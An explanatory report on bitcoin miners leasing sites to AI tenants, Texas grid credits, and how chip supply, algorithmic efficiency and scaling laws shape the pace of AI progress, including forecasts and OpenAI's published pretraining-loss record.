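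Many miners have paid their share of construction costs by selling coins. Daodu (2026) reports in *Riot Platforms Sold 79% of Its Bitcoin Last Quarter* that Riot sold 20,264 coins for about $1.5 billion in nine months, mainly to build data centres, and had only 2,418 left at the end of September. Riot's share of the Corsicana construction is $2 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion, while its cash and coins came to $950 million. The spending is spread over almost two years, and Riot can borrow against the lease, but the coin's price has fallen since then, which makes the construction harder to fund. A low coin price makes converting sites more attractive to miners, but it also reduces the money they have to do it.

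Permits can delay even a site with power. In 2025, Texas Senate Bill 6 tightened the rules for new grid connections of 75 MW or more. It makes applicants pay for grid studies and lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency. These rules make an already approved connection more valuable, and Riot says it has one at Rockdale. They also make it harder for a miner to replace a site it has leased out.

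The tenant also needs chips. CoreWeave rents out mainly Nvidia GPUs, so a late delivery from Nvidia could leave it paying for an empty hall. At Corsicana the tenant owes rent on all 910 MW whether it uses them or not, which protects Riot as long as the tenant can pay. AMD's leases with Core Scientific and Riot make both landlords a little less dependent on Nvidia, but AMD buys its wafers, memory and packaging from largely the same suppliers as Nvidia.

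### Can flexible miners help the grid?

Miners often argue that they help the grid because they can switch off within minutes and lose only the coins they would have mined. Riot buys power in Texas at a fixed price. When the market price rises above what it can earn by mining with a megawatt-hour (MWh), Riot makes more money by stopping and taking a credit for the unused power. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, also pays it to be ready to stop. In the first quarter of 2026, Riot would have gained by stopping whenever power was worth more than about $65 per MWh. An AI tenant spends about $880 on chips, rent and electricity for every MWh its equipment uses, so it has little reason to stop unless the price of power reaches roughly that level.

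Riot's credits came to $55.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, or 16% of its mining revenue. In the third quarter, they reduced its mining loss from $37.7 million to $13 million.

It is less clear whether other customers gain. A miner that switches off during a heatwave frees up power that it would otherwise have used, and for the rest of the year it adds to demand. Its purchases could help pay for power stations that serve everyone when the miner is off, or they could just raise prices for everyone else. Riot's credits show that the grid operator values quick cuts in demand, but not that Texans are better off with the miner there.

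Sharing a site with AI makes sense mainly during construction. A miner can run its old machines until the new halls are ready, and 100 MW of mining earns about $24 million a year before the cost of machines at Riot's first-quarter margin, but nothing at December's prices. Once the tenant has moved in, less power is left to share. If an AI data centre with a 100 MW connection left 20 MW unused on average, mining with that power would bring in about $5 million a year at the first-quarter margin, compared with rent of $150 million or more. The tenant may also pay for the whole connection, as it does at Corsicana, and would have to agree to let the miner use the spare power.

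## How does the supply of chips affect the pace of AI progress?

With more chips, AI developers can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Better algorithms let them do more of all three with the chips they already have, so slower growth in the supply of chips doesn't slow AI progress by the same proportion. At recent rates, better chips provide about a fifth of the growth in useful computing power, and losing a tenth of the supply to another use would delay AI progress by about six weeks. Researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving as fast if chips were scarce.

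### Effective compute

Effective compute combines progress in hardware and software:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency.

The product of the first two factors is the computing power a developer buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how much the developer gets out of that computing power. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

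Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023, on two standard collections of text, to estimate how fast that factor grows. The computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year (2^(12/8)). The table combines this with the growth in spending on AI chips in 2025 and the average improvement in price-performance since 2023.

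| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.56× | 0.64 | 24% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.58 | 21% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.83× | 1.50 | 55% |
| Effective compute | 6.6× | 2.72 | 100% |

The share due to price-performance ranges from 16 to 28%, depending on where the algorithmic estimate falls within its interval. That estimate is also the oldest of the three, and it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. From 2012 to 2023, computing grew faster than algorithmic efficiency, and Ho and colleagues attribute more of the improvement in language models to computing than to algorithms.

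### Why steady gains need multiplied computing

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data. The usual measure of error is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 40%, the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, or about 0.92. The pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text, and lower is better.

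In 2022, researchers at Google's AI company DeepMind fitted a scaling law that many others have since used:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. E is the floor, the part of the text that no model could predict however large it was. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If the developer divides a computing budget C between parameters and data in the best way, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.154. (The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28).)

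Ten times the computing therefore reduces the gap between the loss and its floor to 70% of its previous size (10^−0.154 = 0.70). If a model starts with a gap of 0.25, a tenfold increase in computing brings it down to 0.175, a hundredfold increase to 0.123 and a thousandfold increase to 0.086. Each step takes ten times as much computing as the last and reduces the loss by less. Halving the gap takes about 90 times the computing. Even the fivefold yearly growth in training compute of the early 2020s would have reduced the gap by only 22% a year without better algorithms.

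Small reductions in loss can still matter a lot to users. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. The scaling law doesn't predict this improvement because it covers only the average error on text. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss leaves out what the model learns later through reinforcement learning.

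### If chips had stopped improving

The computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8 times that of a year earlier, because spending rose 1.56-fold and performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold. At that rate, the computing power sold doubles about every 8 months. With the growth in spending alone, it would have doubled about every 19 months.

That year was unusually good for chips. At the average improvement of 49% a year, computing sold doubles every 10 months, so the loss is a little smaller, but it still compounds. After four years without better chips, the same spending buys about a fifth as much computing as it would have if chips had kept improving at the average rate (1 / 1.49⁴ = 0.20).

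The end of cheaper transistors would not by itself cause a stop like this. From the P100 to the GB300, the number of transistors a dollar buys rose by only 11% a year. Without that gain, price-performance would still grow by 35% a year, and the amount of computing sold would double every 11 months instead of every 10. The 19-month doubling time applies only if the gains from design run out too, which is a serious possibility in the long run.

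Better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown if chips stopped improving. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.4-fold a year without better chips, compared with 6.6-fold with them. It would double every 5.6 months instead of every 4.4.

Spending would probably have changed too, though it's hard to say in which direction. A developer that needs a certain amount of computing for its next model has to spend more if chips don't improve. But its products would also cost more to run, which would reduce sales and make investors more cautious. To match the actual growth in computing without better chips, buyers would have had to increase spending 2.8-fold in one year. The largest data-centre owners used up their free cash flow while increasing spending much more slowly than that, so they could have made up only part of the difference.

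### If another use takes part of the supply

Suppose the supply of chips doubles every D months and another use always takes a share s of what AI would otherwise get. AI then receives (1 − s) of the supply, and has to wait until the supply has grown by a factor of 1 / (1 − s) to reach the level it would have had. That takes

delay = D × log₂(1 / (1 − s)).

Juniewicz and You found that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every 9 months. With D = 9, losing a 10% share causes a delay of 9 × 0.152 = 1.4 months.

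| Share taken | Delay if supply doubles every 9 months | Delay if supply doubles every 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 25% | 3.7 months | 7.9 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 19 months |

The delay stays constant as long as the share does. It is short because supply grows so fast. If chips stopped improving, the same share would cause about twice the delay.

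Mining takes about 2% of the most advanced wafers. If those wafers would otherwise be split among all other buyers in proportion to their current shares, mining would delay AI progress by eight days. If they would all go to AI instead, the relevant share would be about 7% of the combined total for mining and AI in 2026, and the delay would be about four weeks. A shortage of memory or packaging would shorten the delay.

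The formula assumes a fixed supply, but manufacturers expand in response to demand, as TSMC did in Nanjing in 2018. If miners' orders pay for additional capacity, miners reduce the supply for AI by less than their share suggests, and AI companies may be able to use that capacity after the miners leave. But a foundry that has lost one group of customers may expand more slowly for the next.

An average delay also doesn't show how unevenly a shortage affects buyers. A large developer with a long-term contract may lose nothing while a start-up or university group gets no chips. Total supply falls by 10% whether every buyer loses a tenth of its chips or 10% of buyers lose all of theirs, but in the second case those buyers are delayed for as long as the shortage lasts. The effect on the field depends on whether anyone else was doing the same work.

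Unlike a permanent loss of chip production, a single interruption can cause a delay that shrinks over time. For example, an earthquake might stop all production for three months while manufacturers keep building new factories, then return to their planned output. With steady growth and a nine-month doubling time, three months of production make up about 21% of all the chips ever sold, so AI is three months behind when production restarts. A year later, the total has grown so much that the missing chips are only 8% of it, and the delay is about five weeks. After two years, it is less than two weeks. If the earthquake also delayed the new factories by three months, AI would stay three months behind.

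### What forecasters assumed about hardware

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is one of the best-known forecasts to rely on chip trends. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system. She then estimated when a developer could afford them, given trends in the three factors that make up effective compute.

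| | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | doubled every 1.7 years, 2023–2025 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | about $1.3 billion for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | doubles every 2 to 3 years | doubled about every 8 months, 2012–2023 |

(The cost of GPT-6 Astra follows from its estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with H100s at 40% of their peak speed and an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out experiments and staff.)

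Her assumptions about chips and money have held up well. They imply that the largest training run grows about 1.9-fold a year after 2025, or 2.1-fold in 14 months. Published estimates suggest that it grew 1.9-fold in the 14 months between xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Total spending on AI has grown much faster than spending on the largest single run, because most chips are now used for other work.

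Cotra's forecast was further off on software. If software efficiency doubles every 8 months instead of every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 100 times more over the six years since the forecast. At the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the difference is only about sevenfold, and their data end in 2023. Still, someone who knew in 2020 exactly how chip prices would change could easily have been wrong about AI by many years. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

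In a 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined whether AI training would be limited by the supply of power, chips and training data, or by delays in passing data between chips. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, a run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible. It expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production, as they did in 2025.

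In September 2026, the largest published training run was about nine months behind that path. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, so fourfold annual growth would have led to about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP three and a half years later. GPT-6 Astra used roughly a third of that. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from here.

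The world should have enough chips for a training run of that size by the end of 2030. A six-month run at 40% of peak speed needs about 32 million H100-equivalents. If buyers keep spending what they spent in 2026 and price-performance rises by 49% a year, the world will have around 450 million by then, and the run would use 7% of them. If spending stayed flat and price-performance stopped improving, there would be about 185 million, and the run would use 17%. Using that many chips would be very expensive for one developer, but physically possible. Powering them for one run could be harder than making them.

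### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, which outside forecasters had lacked. OpenAI measured the models' prediction error, or loss, on part of its own code that they had not seen in training. Pachocki (2026) proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use this loss to compare models and agree on safety limits.

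The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the later model gave it 47% (e^−0.76 = 0.47).

Most of that improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, one before February 2026 and one after. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and 0.156 a year in the second, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and 2.7 years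 at the old one.

Under a scaling law we would expect the opposite, since each further reduction in loss takes more computing than the last. Unless the measurements are misleading, effective compute must have grown much faster than before. How much faster depends on the floor of the scaling law for OpenAI's code, which outsiders don't know. With the DeepMind exponent, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes only 3 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, but 19 times if it is 0.5 and 74 times if it is 0.6. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

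The break has a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then used two years of accumulated research and a large reserve of computing power in quick succession. OpenAI's president had described the model from around that time as the result of two years of research. The next model came five or six months later, which also left enough time for one large training run, since these usually take three to four months.

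OpenAI's hardware fits this account. Its computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which span nearly the same period, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. So the added chips did little for pretraining until OpenAI had a method that could use them. Because the chips were already there, progress was then faster than any yearly growth in supply would have allowed. A shortage of chips in 2024 might therefore have had no visible effect on pretraining until 2026.

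The measurements could also exaggerate the break. Don't Worry About the Vase reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI does acknowledge that it used only a small amount of test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to guess. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the newer models' losses look too high compared with GPT-4's, and the curve before 2026 looks too flat.

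The timing of AI progress looks different on other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining loss had hardly changed when the first of those models appeared. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

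The 2026 break in the loss, however, doesn't show up in two broad capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A better pretrained model would then add less to the index if it made poorer use of long answers. METR gave this hypothesis in a research note that went through less review than its usual reports.

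### How far can algorithms replace chips?

Reinforcement learning supports both sides of this dispute, because it replaced chips for a while and then needed a lot of them. It let OpenAI improve its models for about two years without much better pretraining, and even with a smaller training run. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI explains that developers had been increasing the computing for this later stage of training much faster than for pretraining. At first this added little to the total, because the later stage was small. Once it made up a large part of the total, tripling it would nearly triple the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and GPT-6 Astra later set the published record.

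A recent estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seems to suggest that computing for training matters very little. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In the group's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

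The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff and existing AI models can keep looking for better algorithms during those six weeks, and the next training run benefits from what they find. The same group estimates that delaying the use of new models in research would have a much larger effect. If developers waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research, full automation of that research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later.

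In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model of when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive to run a similar calculation. A 60-day waiting period delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day period delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the waiting periods because slower research in one round leads to weaker tools in the next. They are still only months because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

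None of these results directly measures the effect of a chip shortage. A company that postpones a training run can still use its chips for experiments, but one that can't get chips loses the experiments too. Experiments, trial runs and unreleased models together used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

How much the loss of experiments matters depends on whether researchers can make up for it by thinking harder. Two simple formulas show the range of views. Let K be the computing available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or AI, both set to 1 at the start:

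- If research output is √(K × L), labour can replace computing without limit. Ten times the labour with the same chips raises output 3.2-fold.
- If research output is 2 / (1/K + 1/L), labour soon runs into a shortage of experiments. Ten times the labour raises output only 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can double it.

Recent evidence is against the second formula. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI companies have already achieved roughly a twofold speed-up from additional research labour without running short of computing. That rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but computing could still become a limit later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. The evidence is weaker because AI companies were adding chips quickly at the time, which would have relieved a shortage of computing for experiments, and because some of the faster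 progress, in Davidson's view, came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find.

A METR researcher, speaking personally in public comments quoted on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

Even under the first formula, a chip shortage can have a lasting effect on progress. Suppose a shortage permanently reduces a developer's computing by 25%, and algorithms improve in proportion to research output. Research output falls by 13% (√0.75 = 0.87), so algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.3 times a year instead of 1.5. The developer starts with the delay from having fewer chips, then falls almost another month behind each year. This continues until the lost research stops mattering, for example because the easier improvements have all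 been found and everyone slows down. The earlier calculation gave a fixed delay of 3.7 months because it counted only the loss of chips, not the slower algorithmic progress.

Some algorithms also help only at large training scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the invented example of a design that uses only part of the model for each token and is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stop growing, researchers may never see the larger gain. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress in the historical data may therefore have depended on having more chips.

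Davidson thinks this matters little to the question of whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed number of chips. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training scale changes little in that time, so their figures should include little of this effect. But that is a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. The effect is a larger problem for an estimate like Ho and colleagues', which covers eleven years in which training compute grew many thousandfold.

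Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to run finished models. Li found that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold a year, with a factor of 2.6 coming from additional computing and 1.8 from getting more work out of each unit of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that Epoch AI now keeps a separate index of inference performance because raw speed can greatly understate such improvements. On this index, capacity doubled every 5.4 months, compared with every 8.7 months by raw speed. Sevilla estimates that demand has grown even faster.

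As researchers use AI more, chips become harder to replace in one respect, because AI labour runs on them. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. The computing power sold worldwide doubles every nine months. At those rates, if coding agents used 1% of a company's chips, they would need all of them in about seven or eight months. OpenAI will have to slow the growth in its use of agents long before then, or take chips away from experiments and customers.
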